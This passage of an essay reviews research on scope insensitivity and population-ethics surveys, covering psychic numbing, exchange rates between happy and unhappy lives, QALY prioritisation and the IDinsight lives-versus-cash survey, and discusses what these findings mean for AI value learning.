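The plane experiment gives some reason to doubt that numbing is a simple curve over deaths. In one version, 93% of the large camp's victims already had clean water. The plane would save 1,500 people, or 2% of the victims there, so the camp must have had about 75,000 victims, with some 5,250 still needing water. In one of the small camps, about 3,170 people still needed it. If respondents had reacted to the number of people still in danger, they would have judged these two cases fairly similarly, and both far more favourably than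 sending the plane to a large camp where about 71,000 people needed water. Instead, they marked down the large camps about equally, whether 5,250 or 71,000 people still needed water. They seem to have judged mainly by the share of victims the plane would save, which was 45% in the small camps and 2% in the large ones.

In a third experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues told 165 students that three diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year, and asked how many lives a treatment for each would have to save to deserve $10 million. About 65% said a treatment had to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000 lives, or about $1,100 per life for the first disease and $100 for the third. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100 lives, or $100,000 per life.

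The same students then ranked three treatments, this time knowing how many lives each would save. Now 60% put them in order of lives saved, and only 16% in order of the proportion saved. Many of the students who had let the size of the disease affect their answers in the first task therefore ignored it in the second.

Later experiments have also found that people think in proportions. In *One life of ours equals X lives of theirs*, Mata and Vaz (2026) asked 200 people to compare ten deaths in a small village with ten deaths in a village four or eight times as large. About 70% leaned towards judging the deaths in the small village as worse. This may be reasonable, because one of the three questions was where people would suffer more, and ten deaths probably do disrupt a small community more.

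The responses in Mata and Vaz's second study are harder to defend on those grounds. American students stated how many lives lost in a larger country would be as tragic as one life lost in a country with a quarter of the population. When the United States was the smaller country, 54% gave a number above one. When it was the larger, and proportional reasoning would have made American lives count for less, only 30% did. Both versions of the question encouraged proportional answers by first pointing out the difference in population. Unlike the perception of brightness, then, people's judgments of how many deaths are equally tragic can depend on whose lives are lost.

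If raters judge outcomes by the proportion of people saved, a system also needs data on how many people they thought were in danger. They might rate saving a million people out of two million above saving ten million out of ten billion, so their answers would be weak evidence of the value of a million lives.

### Counting the saved or counting the dead

Numbing can make the same person too cautious or too reckless, depending on how the options are described. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, people become less sensitive to gains and losses as the amounts grow. Suppose ten billion people are in danger, and a rater values lives saved with the exponent of 0.32 from the war study. As before, the rater will take the gamble only if p is at least about 1 in 19.

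Now suppose the rater reads the same options as numbers of deaths. The safe programme leaves 9,999 million people dead for certain, while the gamble leaves either nobody or ten billion people dead. To someone who is numb to large tolls, 9,999 million deaths feel almost as bad as ten billion, so the safe programme seems to achieve almost nothing. With the same exponent, they will take the gamble once its chance of saving everyone reaches about 1 in 31,000. A rater with linear values would switch at 1 in 10,000 under both descriptions. This calculation applies the exponent far outside the range of the data, but the direction of the effect depends only on diminishing sensitivity to both lives saved and deaths.

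### Does concern fall as numbers rise?

Slovic has proposed several curves for how the value of saving lives might depend on how many are saved. Two, a straight line and a curve that steepens, show how he thinks people should value lives. In a talk reported by The Psychologist, he argued that people's actions follow neither, because feelings override analytic judgement and "the feeling system can't count". His third curve levels off, as numbing predicts.

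In the most pessimistic curve, concern eventually falls as the number of people rises, a pattern psychologists call compassion fade. Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll describe a version in which feeling is strongest for one person, starts to fade at two, and collapses at some higher number. This would be the worst curve for a system to learn because, unlike even the flattest rising curve, it favours saving fewer people once concern starts to fall. It would also be hard to correct afterwards, because a curve that rises and then falls gives two different numbers of people the same value, so the number can't be recovered from the value.

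Much of the evidence for compassion fade concerns very small groups. In one experiment, people gave more to help one child than to help two, even though they didn't think their money was less likely to do good with two. This suggests that feeling can fade even when the numbers are small, but it doesn't show that concern keeps falling between a million people and ten billion. Slovic wrote that his account needed further testing, particularly on how mental images and feeling relate to sensitivity to numbers.

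Donations to disaster relief also suggest that people respond to some numbers. *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* found that donations after natural disasters depended on how many people had died but not on how many survivors were affected, even though survivors are the ones who benefit from aid. A system that inferred values from these donations might send help to the disaster with the most deaths even if another had left far more people in need.

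### The death tolls people have seen

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara offered a different explanation of numbing in 2009, which Olivola summarised in the British Academy Review (2010). They argue that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember from the news or conversation, rather than against a fixed internal scale. How shocking it seems depends on its rank, the share of remembered tolls that it exceeds.

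Suppose someone remembers ten events with death tolls of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 60, 300, 2,000 and 230,000. A new toll of 10 exceeds four of these and scores 0.4, while a toll of 25 exceeds six and scores 0.6. But tolls of 1,000 and 1,015 both exceed eight and score 0.8. Fifteen extra deaths therefore raise the score of the small disaster but not the large one.

This person is insensitive to large tolls because they remember few large disasters, and people generally hear of few because deadlier events are rarer. Knopoff and Sornette (1995), in *Earthquake Death Tolls*, found that a power law describes the number of deaths in the very largest earthquakes of the twentieth century. Suppose the tolls a person remembers also follow a power law, so that the share of them exceeding x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest toll they remember and a is positive. The score of a toll x is then

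1 − (m/x)^a,

which approaches 1 as x grows but never reaches it. Their account therefore leads to a bounded value function, even if the person has never decided that the value of lives has a limit.

Olivola and Sagara tested their explanation with experiments and a survey. In the experiments, changing the distribution of deadly events that people saw changed which risks they would take in decisions about lives. In the survey, people in Japan and the United States showed more diminishing sensitivity than people in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more common. The experiments are better evidence than the survey because these countries also differ in many other ways.

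People also see a skewed sample of what happens. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy* cites a study of American television news by Eisensee and Strömberg, which found that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that killed one. If Olivola and Sagara are right, broadcasters' decisions about what to cover influence which death tolls a rater considers large.

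Their explanation also casts doubt on whether raters have a stable value for a system to learn, as do experiments with money. Stewart, Reimers and Harris changed the apparent shape of people's value functions by changing the amounts and probabilities on offer. At face value, this conflicts with the idea that the functions reflect stable preferences. But *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes* proposes a new interpretation of the effects, so they may not refute that idea.

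### Death tolls nobody has seen

Any toll larger than all those a person remembers gets the highest possible score. The person with ten remembered events would give both a million deaths and ten billion deaths a score of 1. If they judged lives saved in the same way, they would refuse the ten-billion gamble unless it was certain to succeed. Someone who also remembers reading about the world wars has a few larger tolls to compare with, so a million might score 0.95 and the required chance of success would fall to 95%. No event has killed billions of people, so nobody has a remembered toll that large to compare with, and scope elasticity would be zero above that level.

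That prediction is probably too strong, since people can calculate as well as remember. A rater who notices that one number is ten thousand times another can see that the difference is large without remembering a comparable disaster. Researchers could also show raters larger tolls before asking for their judgements, much as Olivola and Sagara did on a smaller scale. But the researchers would then be choosing the comparisons, and a different list could produce different values. They would need a reason, independent of the raters' answers, to prefer one list to another.

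The experiments on feeling used much smaller numbers than the gamble does. The largest toll that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues gave their students was 290,000. That is close to the Haitian government's estimate of 230,000 deaths from the 2010 earthquake, which McCarthy (2010), in *Death Toll from Haiti’s Earthquake in Perspective*, describes as the deadliest natural disaster in 20 years. Ten billion is about 34,000 times 290,000, whereas the largest toll in the disease experiment was only 19 times the smallest. If someone fits a curve to those answers and extends it to ten billion, the result therefore depends almost entirely on which curve they chose.

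The number-line studies covered larger quantities, up to 4.8 billion in the training experiment and a trillion in Landy, Silbert and Goldin's work, but they mainly measured where people placed numbers on a line. A system might have to consider far larger outcomes, such as one involving 10^30 lives, which is 10^18 times a trillion. Few raters know a word for 10^30, so they would probably have to read it as an exponent. Chesney and Matthews's result suggests that this unfamiliar notation alone could make their answers look logarithmic.

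## How many happy lives outweigh an unhappy one

Those experiments involve only lives saved or lost. A system that compared possible futures would also have to weigh good lives against bad ones. For example, a planet with ten billion flourishing people and ten million in agony is better than an empty one only if the happiness outweighs the suffering. Few researchers have tried to find out how much happiness people think that would take.

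### Equivalence numbers for suffering

In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus (2018) proposed asking people for equivalence numbers. In his sample question, X people live in a utopia where everyone is kind, intelligent and free of involuntary suffering, but 100 other people in the same world suffer extremely. Respondents state the smallest X for which they would want to create this world. An answer of 10,000 means they require at least 100 flourishing lives for each life of extreme suffering.

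Althaus wanted to compare the ratio of happy to unhappy lives that a person would accept with the balance of good and bad they expect from the future. Suppose someone expects 1,000 times as much good as bad. If they would accept a ratio of 100 to 1, they should see the future as well worth having and favour work that prevents human extinction. If they require 100,000 to 1, they should care more about preventing futures with a lot of suffering.

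Althaus expected the answers to be unstable. People might give a different ratio if the question was about preserving a world instead of creating one, or if the happiness and suffering belonged to the same person. Their ratios might also depend on the kind of suffering. For example, someone might want many years of flourishing in return for a minute of torture, but only an hour in return for a week of depression. He also expected scope insensitivity to distort some answers, and thought many people's ratios would shift over years or even weeks.

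He still thought the numbers were worth collecting. He argued that even if people more or less invent them, reasoning from them often introduces fewer biases than inventing the whole decision. Some answers also leave room for error. The person who requires 100,000 happy lives for each unhappy one, but expects only 1,000, could have set the requirement 50 times too high and would still need more happy lives than they expect.

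Althaus suggested giving a few hundred people thirty such dilemmas and ranking their answers to each. If the same people gave the highest numbers every time, the answers would reflect a general attitude to suffering, even if the numbers depended on the wording. The ranking would be of limited use to a value-learning system, because it would show who gives suffering more weight but not how much more.

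### Worlds of a thousand people

Althaus later worked on the first large study of such judgements, *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, all Americans recruited online. In one, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some constantly felt as if they were falling in love, and the rest constantly felt as if someone were torturing them. On average, participants said that 76% would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants, asked what share of the time each person would have to be happy, gave an average of 75%.

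Torture is probably more intense than falling in love, so these answers don't show that people give suffering extra moral weight. In another experiment, the researchers therefore described mild experiences and told participants that the good and bad ones were equally intense, so anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. The average share fell to 62%, or 1.6 to 1. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants gave 50% or 51%, as someone who weighed happiness and suffering equally would.

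The researchers also varied the intensity of happiness and suffering. They showed participants a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), on which −1 and +1 were only just worse and better than neutral. Four separate groups then judged worlds with different mixtures. The last column of the table shows the ratio at which the scale points would add up to zero.

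| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share required | Happy people per unhappy person | Ratio from adding scale points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 2.6 | 1 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 4.5 | 100 |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 1.8 | 1 |

The answers moved in the right direction, but only slightly. Between the second and third rows, the ratio in the last column rises 10,000-fold, while the ratio participants required rises 2.8-fold. If we treat relative intensity as a quantity, the elasticity is 0.11, about as low as for the Norwegian oil spills before correcting for beliefs.

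In a world of 100 people, the third row means that 82 people who feel barely better than neutral can make up for 18 who suffer as badly as anyone can imagine, even though the scale points for that world add up to −1,718. The second row means that 62 people in perfect bliss are only just enough to make up for 38 who feel slightly worse than neutral, even though the points add up to 6,162. Taken literally, the third row implies that suffering counts for about a twentieth of its value on the scale, and the second implies that it counts for more than 160 times that value. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a system that fitted a single weight for suffering would get at least one of these worlds badly wrong.

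### Wording and the width of the scale

Althaus has since said that apparently irrelevant changes in wording sometimes affected the answers more than intensity did. In a pilot study, participants stated how many extremely happy people a world of 1,000 would need for each extremely unhappy person. The median answer was 8.5, compared with 3 to 4 for the percentage version. The two versions are equivalent, since a ratio of 8.5 to 1 is a share of 89%. Changing the wording at least doubled the ratio, whereas making the suffering a hundred times worse on the scale raised it only from 1.6 to 2.6 in a world whose happy people were in bliss.

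A percentage scale also limits the answers people can give. If h is the percentage of happy people, the ratio of happy to unhappy people is h/(100 − h), so 90% means 9 to 1, 98% means 49 to 1 and 99% means 99 to 1. If people answer in whole numbers, the only higher answer is 100%, which means that no amount of happiness could make up for even one unhappy person. Someone whose true ratio is a thousand or a million to one therefore has to understate it or claim it is infinite. Decimals would help only a little, because a world of 1,000 people can't have a finite ratio above 999 to 1.

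Some people want ratios beyond that range. In another pilot, 172 participants considered pushing a button to create a world with 10 people who generally suffered and X who were generally happy. The median X was 1,000, or 100 to 1, just above the highest finite ratio that a whole-number percentage can record. Caviola and colleagues also describe a study by Rozin and Royzman in which 14 people refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. The least pleasure any of them would accept was 800 minutes. When the pleasure was instead spread across many people, with a minute for each, all but one participant said no number of people would be enough.

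People can be just as unwilling to trade when the suffering would be their own. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a survey of 99 people by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. About 45% said no number of extra happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering. An open-ended question lets people give this answer, but researchers must then decide how to average "infinite" with finite answers such as 3.

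### Judging a world and creating it

The button may also have raised the ratios. Caviola and colleagues report from preliminary studies that people required more happiness to create a world than to call it good. They suggest that people may think one outcome is better than another but still think it is wrong to bring it about.

This distinction may also explain some conflicting answers about adding a single person. When participants imagined a world of a million neutral people, they rated adding an extremely happy person 5.1 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), and adding an extremely unhappy person 3.1, each about one point from the midpoint of 4. But Althaus describes a pilot in which 101 participants considered a magical machine that could create a happy or an unhappy adult at the push of a button. On a similar scale from extremely bad to extremely good, they rated pushing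 the button only 4.4 for a happy person and 1.4 for an unhappy one. He attributes the lopsided result to the machine or the button.

This difference in wording matters for value learning. If people judge the act of creating a world more harshly than they judge the world itself, a system that acts on ratings of outcomes, like the one Soares outlined, could do things its own raters would have refused to do.

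People may appear to weigh suffering more heavily in whole populations than in one added person simply because the study asked only what share of happy people would make a world positive overall. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two of the study in 2025. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, called some of its results seemingly contradictory. According to Reinstein, who wrote about the evaluations, Bruers suggested also asking what share of unhappy people would make a world negative overall. Someone might call a world positive only if at least 62% of its people are happy, and negative only if at least 62% are unhappy. They would be weighing happiness and suffering equally, but the original question would make it look as though suffering counted 1.6 times as much.

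### From a thousand to ten billion

Answers about worlds of 1,000 people can't show whether the exchange rate stays the same in larger populations. Suppose a person values each unhappy life at −3, however many there are, but values H happy lives at H/(1 + H/10,000,000,000), which approaches a ceiling of ten billion. In a small world, this person would say, like someone with linear values, that about 3,000 happy lives outweigh 1,000 unhappy ones. But a billion unhappy lives would require 4.3 billion happy ones, three billion would require 90 billion, and no number of happy lives could outweigh 3.4 billion unhappy ones.

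Caviola and colleagues tested larger populations by asking 789 people to compare two civilisations, one ten times the size of the other. The civilisations would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. One group of participants compared civilisations where everyone was happy, and the other compared civilisations where everyone was unhappy. Both groups then made the same comparisons for civilisations where everyone's life was exactly neutral. The table gives the average ratings, where 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, 4 is no preference and 7 is a strong preference for the larger one.

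| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but they also preferred one billion to ten billion. The four shapes of value introduced at the start cannot produce this reversal, because they always rise with the number of happy lives. When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, participants gave a median of 1.5 million. Several mentioned overcrowding in their comments, although the question had ruled it out. If many others had the same worry, the ratings are for a more crowded world than the one the question described.

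Meanwhile, the preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the numbers rose, a pattern Caviola and colleagues call asymmetric scope sensitivity. The Center for Reducing Suffering concludes that people on average think preventing a very large miserable population is more valuable than creating a very large happy one. It expects this difference to persist, and perhaps grow, at astronomical scales, but notes that the study didn't include populations that large.

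The neutral ratings make me-too extrapolation risky, because participants increasingly disliked large civilisations even when nobody in them was happy or unhappy.

If we measure each preference from the neutral rating instead of from 4, the preference for more happy people falls from 0.47 points to 0.35 and 0.23 as the civilisations grow, and the preference for fewer unhappy people falls from 1.61 points to 1.42 and 1.16. This correction is rough, since the neutral averages combine both groups. People still care more about the number of unhappy lives than the number of happy ones at every size, but there is no longer any sign that they care more and more about suffering as the numbers rise. The extrapolation to astronomical scales relies on that increase.

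### Averages, totals and second thoughts

People may respond weakly to population size because they focus on average happiness. In another experiment, participants compared a civilisation of four billion people at +60 happiness with one of six billion at +40. Total happiness was equal, but participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier civilisation. Their average rating was 2.25 out of 7, where lower ratings favoured the smaller one. The preference was similar when both populations were a million times smaller.

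Preferring a higher average isn't a mistake in itself, but only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were equal. More than a third calculated the totals as 60 and 40, apparently because they didn't multiply by the number of people. Participants who answered all the checks correctly still preferred the higher average.

Caviola and colleagues then tested whether reflection changed participants' answers. They told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard rather than follow it blindly. Some people in each group compared 1,000 people at +100 with larger but less happy populations, and the rest compared unhappy populations, starting from 1,000 people at −100. The table covers the happy populations, and ratings above 4 favour the larger population.

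| Larger population | Total happiness compared with 1,000 people at +100 | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Reflection raised the ratings by about 0.6 points at every size of the larger population. But making that population 10,000 times bigger raised them by only 0.2 points in one group and 0.3 in the other. Participants who reflected gave more weight to the larger population without becoming noticeably more sensitive to its size. The prompt only told them to think harder, so explaining the totals might have had a different effect.

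Participants' focus on averages produced stranger results when everyone was suffering. They compared a world of 1,000 people at −100 with one that had the same people plus another 1,000 at −90. On average, they judged the second world better, although it only added 1,000 people in almost the worst state imaginable. Reflection weakened this tendency only slightly, and the change for unhappy populations was not statistically significant.

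Yet when the researchers asked in general terms whether it was good for new unhappy people to exist if they were less unhappy than average, participants said it was bad. About 35% of those who judged unhappy populations gave conflicting answers to the two questions. A reward model trained on the comparisons could learn to treat adding miserable people to a miserable world as an improvement. Including the answers to the general question would at least show where more questions were needed.

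### Answers without experience

The researcher Carl Shulman gives little weight to such answers. He notes that some survey respondents say they would rather have $1,000 than a 15% chance of $1 million, which is worth $150,000 on average. He trusts choices more when people have faced a situation many times and can easily learn from the results. People who say that no benefit to others could justify a severe harm still drive and walk outside, accepting a small risk of severe harm for ordinary benefits. Shulman also trusts people to look after their own interests more than those of others.

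Tomasik replied that a person's choices don't necessarily determine what is ethically right. He imagined someone who loves extreme sports and has an accident so painful that they wish they had never been born. Months later, the memory has faded and they take up the sport again. They have in effect decided that the fun outweighs the pain, but they might not have agreed while in agony. Tomasik thinks people can compare moderate pains and pleasures reasonably well, but can't fully grasp extreme suffering while comfortable or properly care about future pleasure while in agony. He adds that even if a person could make that trade for themselves, it might be wrong to impose it on someone else.

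Memory is also an imperfect guide to suffering. OPIS's *How to quantify global human suffering?* describes a pilot survey in which 485 people estimated how long and how intensely they had suffered over a year. They almost certainly overstated many durations, but they also reported extreme suffering that ratings of the present moment may have missed.

Shulman's approach seems better for learning how people trade moderate pains and pleasures within their own lives. It can't supply an exchange rate for billions of people, because nobody has repeated experience of choosing between populations. A system would have to add up individual lives by some rule, which it couldn't learn from those choices. The similar answers for lives (75%) and populations (76%) don't show which rule to use either. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a population by imagining its happiness and suffering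 within a single life, in which case they would be ignoring its size.

The Unjournal's second evaluator, who is anonymous, raised the more basic doubt that participants may have reported social norms, or answered almost at random because the questions forced them into a utilitarian framework. The evaluator's reason was that participants had no experience of choosing between populations and no reward for answering well. Random answers seem unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the required ratios moved in the right direction with intensity. When one experiment let people say that a question made no sense or that they didn't know, fewer than 2% did, though people can find a question sensible without having a settled answer.

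### Applying the ratio to the world

Reinstein searched for follow-up studies of this work and reported finding none, though others have already used its numbers. In *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, Contestabile (2022, last revised 2026) applies them to the World Happiness Report, which uses a survey in which people rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The world average from 2005 to 2011 was 5.3, slightly above the midpoint. Contestabile chooses a weight of 2 for suffering, between the 1.5 and 3 that Caviola and colleagues found. Doubling the weight of all scores from 0 to 4 makes the overall balance negative.

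This shows how much can depend on the exchange rate, but it is weak evidence that suffering predominates. The balance stays positive with a weight of 1, which matches the most common answer when happiness and suffering were equally intense. The result also depends on treating every score below 5 as suffering. In a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, people said on average that they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3 out of 10, and indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. A person at 3 would therefore count as suffering even though, by the second measure, they would rather be alive than dead.

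## Trade-offs in health and aid, and how to combine them

Long before anyone surveyed the public about population ethics, health planners had to decide how many small benefits were worth one large one, because money spent on one treatment can't pay for another. Aid organisations face the same problem when they choose between saving lives and raising incomes. Both have asked the public and had to combine thousands of conflicting answers, including "no number is enough", into a single figure.

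### Oregon's list

In 1990, a state commission in Oregon proposed a ranking of treatments for Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. It ordered them by cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), an amount of health as valuable to a person as one year in full health. As Voorhoeve recounts in *Balancing small against large burdens* (2018), tooth capping ranked above treatment for appendicitis that would otherwise kill the patient. If Oregon had funded treatments from the top of the list until the money ran out, it could have paid for capping teeth while people died of appendicitis.

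Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose capping a tooth costs $40 and makes someone's life 5% better for five years. That is a gain of 0.25 QALYs, at $160 per QALY. Surgery costs $4,000 and gives the patient another 20 healthy years, at $200 per QALY. The same $4,000 would cap 100 teeth and produce 25 QALYs, so capping teeth ranks above the surgery.

Voorhoeve says that public outrage led Oregon to abandon this method. According to *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007), the first ranking also conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, doctors and non-doctors alike. For example, it put cheap, effective treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. So the objection didn't come only from people who had misunderstood the method.

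Oregon kept the idea of a ranked list. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported in July that legislators had raised Medicaid spending by 10% and funded the first 587 of the 709 items. Since 2008, the ranking has started from an ordered list of nine broad categories of care, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013).

### Extra weight, or no adding up

A common explanation for the outrage is that the ranking ignored severity. In surveys that Voorhoeve cites, the median respondent gives extra weight to people with large health burdens, but only by a finite factor. A Norwegian committee on health priorities accordingly proposed counting a QALY three times for someone with a large burden. In the invented example, this would cut the cost of surgery to $67 per weighted QALY and rank it above dental treatment. But if the surgery cost $12,000, it would cost $200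 per weighted QALY and rank below dental treatment again.

Voorhoeve suspects that many people would still object, because they don't think any number of capped teeth can outweigh a life. He draws on a 1996 study in which Ubel and colleagues asked 42 students how many cures of a milder condition would equal the benefit of saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. One condition was a cyst on the hand that caused slight, infrequent pain. Another was a benign brain tumour that caused frequent and often debilitating headaches. Voorhoeve calculates that about 36% of the students gave a number for the tumour but said no number of cysts would be enough. Only about 5% refused to give a number for either.

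A larger American survey by Damschroder and colleagues in 2007 found a similar pattern. Its 827 respondents chose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing up to a million people of something less severe. When the less severe condition was paralysis in one foot, 40% always cured the ten. When it was paraplegia, only 7% did. The researchers then asked those who always cured the ten whether any number of people in the world would change their minds, and 59% said no. Applying that 59% to both conditions, Voorhoeve estimates that about a fifth of respondents would let enough cases of paraplegia outweigh ten cases of quadriplegia, but would not let any number of cases of foot paralysis do so.

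These percentages are rough. Voorhoeve had to assume the same 59% for both conditions, and Ubel's sample was tiny. Answers also depend on the wording. Damschroder and colleagues found that people were far more likely to answer "no number" when asked whom they would cure than when asked which cures would produce an equal benefit. Someone can consistently think that curing a billion cysts produces more total benefit than saving ten lives and still think it would be wrong to choose the cysts. This resembles the gap in Caviola and colleagues' studies between calling a world good and being willing to create it.

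Voorhoeve considers two explanations for these refusals. The first is that people's sense of total benefit approaches a ceiling, which is lower for cysts than for tumours. If the benefit of saving ten lives falls between the two ceilings, enough tumours can outweigh it but no number of cysts can. Voorhoeve doubts this explanation because research on how people perceive numbers suggests that they do so logarithmically, and a logarithm has no ceiling. His objection isn't decisive, because Olivola and Sagara's theory that people rank a death toll against the tolls they remember does produce a ceiling. But their theory concerns deaths and doesn't explain why cysts should have a lower ceiling than tumours.

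In the second explanation, people compare individuals before they count them. If one person's burden is trivial next to another's, they ignore it, however many people share it. Otherwise they add up the burdens. Voorhoeve counts a burden as trivial if the person who has it could not decently put their own cure ahead of a stranger's life. He thinks someone with the brain tumour could decently do this, while someone with the cyst would be "indecently selfish" to do so. Philosophers disagree about whether such a rule is defensible, but a rater who follows it is not misjudging numbers.

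The explanations also suggest different policies. If refusals come from a misperceived ceiling, planners could try to correct the misperception and then use weights like Norway's. If they come from comparing individuals, planners could stop paying for very minor ailments, even where treating them is cost-effective. The Dutch government had announced this policy, but not yet carried it out, when Voorhoeve was writing.

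### Person trade-offs and the chain test

Ubel's question is a person trade-off, in which a rater gives an equivalence number for two groups of patients. A planner might ask the rater to choose between curing ten people with a severe condition and curing 100 people with a milder one. The planner keeps the first group at ten and raises the size of the second if the rater chooses the first, or lowers it if the rater chooses the second, until the rater finds the options equally good. If that happens at 500, the rater values curing one severe case as much as curing 50 milder ones.

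When the severe outcome is death, planners can turn the answer into a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death. If 50 cases of a condition are judged as bad as one death, the condition has a weight of 1/50, or 0.02. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2020) notes that the weight for blindness was 0.6 in 2008. At that weight, preventing ten deaths is worth as much as preventing about 17 cases of lifelong blindness in people of the same age.

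Researchers can check such answers by chaining them. If one case of A equals 10 of B, and one of B equals 10 of C, then one of A should equal 100 of C. But this assumes that the exchange rate is the same at every quantity. The table shows how four raters would answer if they all thought one case of A was ten times as bad as one of B, and one of B ten times as bad as one of C. The bounded rater reaches half the maximum value at 99 people.

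| Rater | Bs equal to one A | Cs equal to one B | Cs equal to that many Bs | Cs equal to one A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, n | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Power, n^0.5 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bounded, n/(n + 99) | 11 | 11 | no number | no number |
| Compares individuals first | 10 | 10 | 100 | no number |

The usual test multiplies the first two answers and compares the result with the last. The linear and power raters both pass, even though their last answers differ by a factor of 100, so passing doesn't show that a rater values people linearly. The bounded rater fails despite having a consistent value function. For this rater, one A equals 11 Bs and one B equals 11 Cs, but no number of Cs equals 11 Bs.

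A better test asks the rater to match the 11 Bs directly. The bounded rater then gives the same answer in the last two columns, as must anyone who assigns each programme a fixed value. The rater who compares individuals first still fails the test, because this rater counts a case of C when the alternative is B but not when it is A. Voorhoeve proposes essentially this test to distinguish between his two explanations.

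A chain can also fail because raters answer carelessly or don't know what they think. Voorhoeve says inconsistent answers were common in both Ubel's and Damschroder's surveys, which he finds unsurprising because the questions were unfamiliar and people had little time to think. A system that learned from such answers should ask again before treating a failed chain as evidence of a rule about individuals.

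The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease, moved to paired comparisons, in which people choose between two health states. These are easier to answer, but they don't establish where zero is on the scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, for example, scores of 1, 2 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 101, 102 and 104, because the gaps between them are the same. Yet the worst condition is four times as bad as the mildest on the first scale and only 3% worse on the second. The study therefore needed separate questions to anchor its scale. Asking how many cases of an illness equal a given number of deaths can do this, but it brings back the difficulties of the person trade-off.

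### Lives and cash in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell needed an exchange rate between lives and income because it compares charities that prevent deaths with charities that give people money. It had used the median of its staff's judgements. In 2019, it paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people similar to those the charities help. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey of 1,820 adults from poor households, fewer than half of whom could both read and write.

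Interviewers first asked what people would pay for a medicine or vaccine that lowered their risk of dying over ten years by 5 in 1,000 or 10 in 1,000. Among those who passed four comprehension checks, the average offer rose from $393 to $754 when the same people priced both, an elasticity of 0.94. That is far higher than in the bird survey, though the quantity only doubled. But one check excluded anyone who offered more for the smaller reduction, which makes the remaining group look more sensitive to quantity. In the full sample, the elasticity was 0.55, or 0.24 when comparing only the first product each person saw.

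Very small risks were harder still. One question offered three vaccines, which cut a risk of 50 in 1,000 to 20 in 10,000, 40 in 1,000 or 30 in 1,000. Only 34% chose the first, which was the most effective, about as many as would have by guessing. Redfern and colleagues note that people with more education also struggle when the denominator changes. A rater who struggles with this can't be relied on to distinguish p = 0.0001 from p = 0.001 in the ten-billion gamble.

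The other main method avoided probabilities and asked respondents to imagine deciding for their community. In the wording given in IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019), one programme saved six children under five and gave $1,000 each to five very poor families. The other saved five children and gave $1,000 each to more families. Someone who switched to the second programme when the number of families was between 45 and 55 valued one child's life at 40 to 50 cash transfers.

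Each respondent made three such choices, with up to 105 families receiving money. If respondents chose to save the extra child every time, interviewers raised the offer to 1,000 transfers, and then to 10,000. About 38% still chose to save the child, turning down roughly $10 million for their community. The share was 24% in Kenya and 52% in Ghana.

Their reasons for refusing varied. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* reports that many respondents thought life had inherent value and no amount of money could justify giving up the chance to save one. Only these respondents were refusing the trade itself. According to Redfern and colleagues, others doubted that the cash would be properly distributed or spent, so their refusals were partly about the programme. Some may also have worried about seeming callous to the interviewer.

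### How the survey counted refusals

Redfern and colleagues kept the refusers in their main estimate but used only each person's first three choices, so someone who would never switch looked the same as someone who would have switched at 110 families. They fitted a model like Bradley-Terry that scored each programme as the number of lives saved times one weight, plus the number of transfers times another. Dividing the weight for lives by the weight for transfers gives the value of a life in transfers.

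The result was 91 transfers, or about $91,000, with a standard error of 44 and a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 178. The estimate was 14.5 transfers for Kenya and 201 for Ghana, where the standard error was 1,352. Refusers cause this uncertainty because their choices don't respond to cash. This pulls the weight on transfers towards zero, and the model divides by that weight to get the estimate.

A deeper problem is that the Ghanaian estimate of 201 comes from the assumed shape of the model's curve. The exchange rate is the point at which the model predicts that half of people would choose each programme, but the survey never reached that point in Ghana because more than half of the respondents refused at every number offered.

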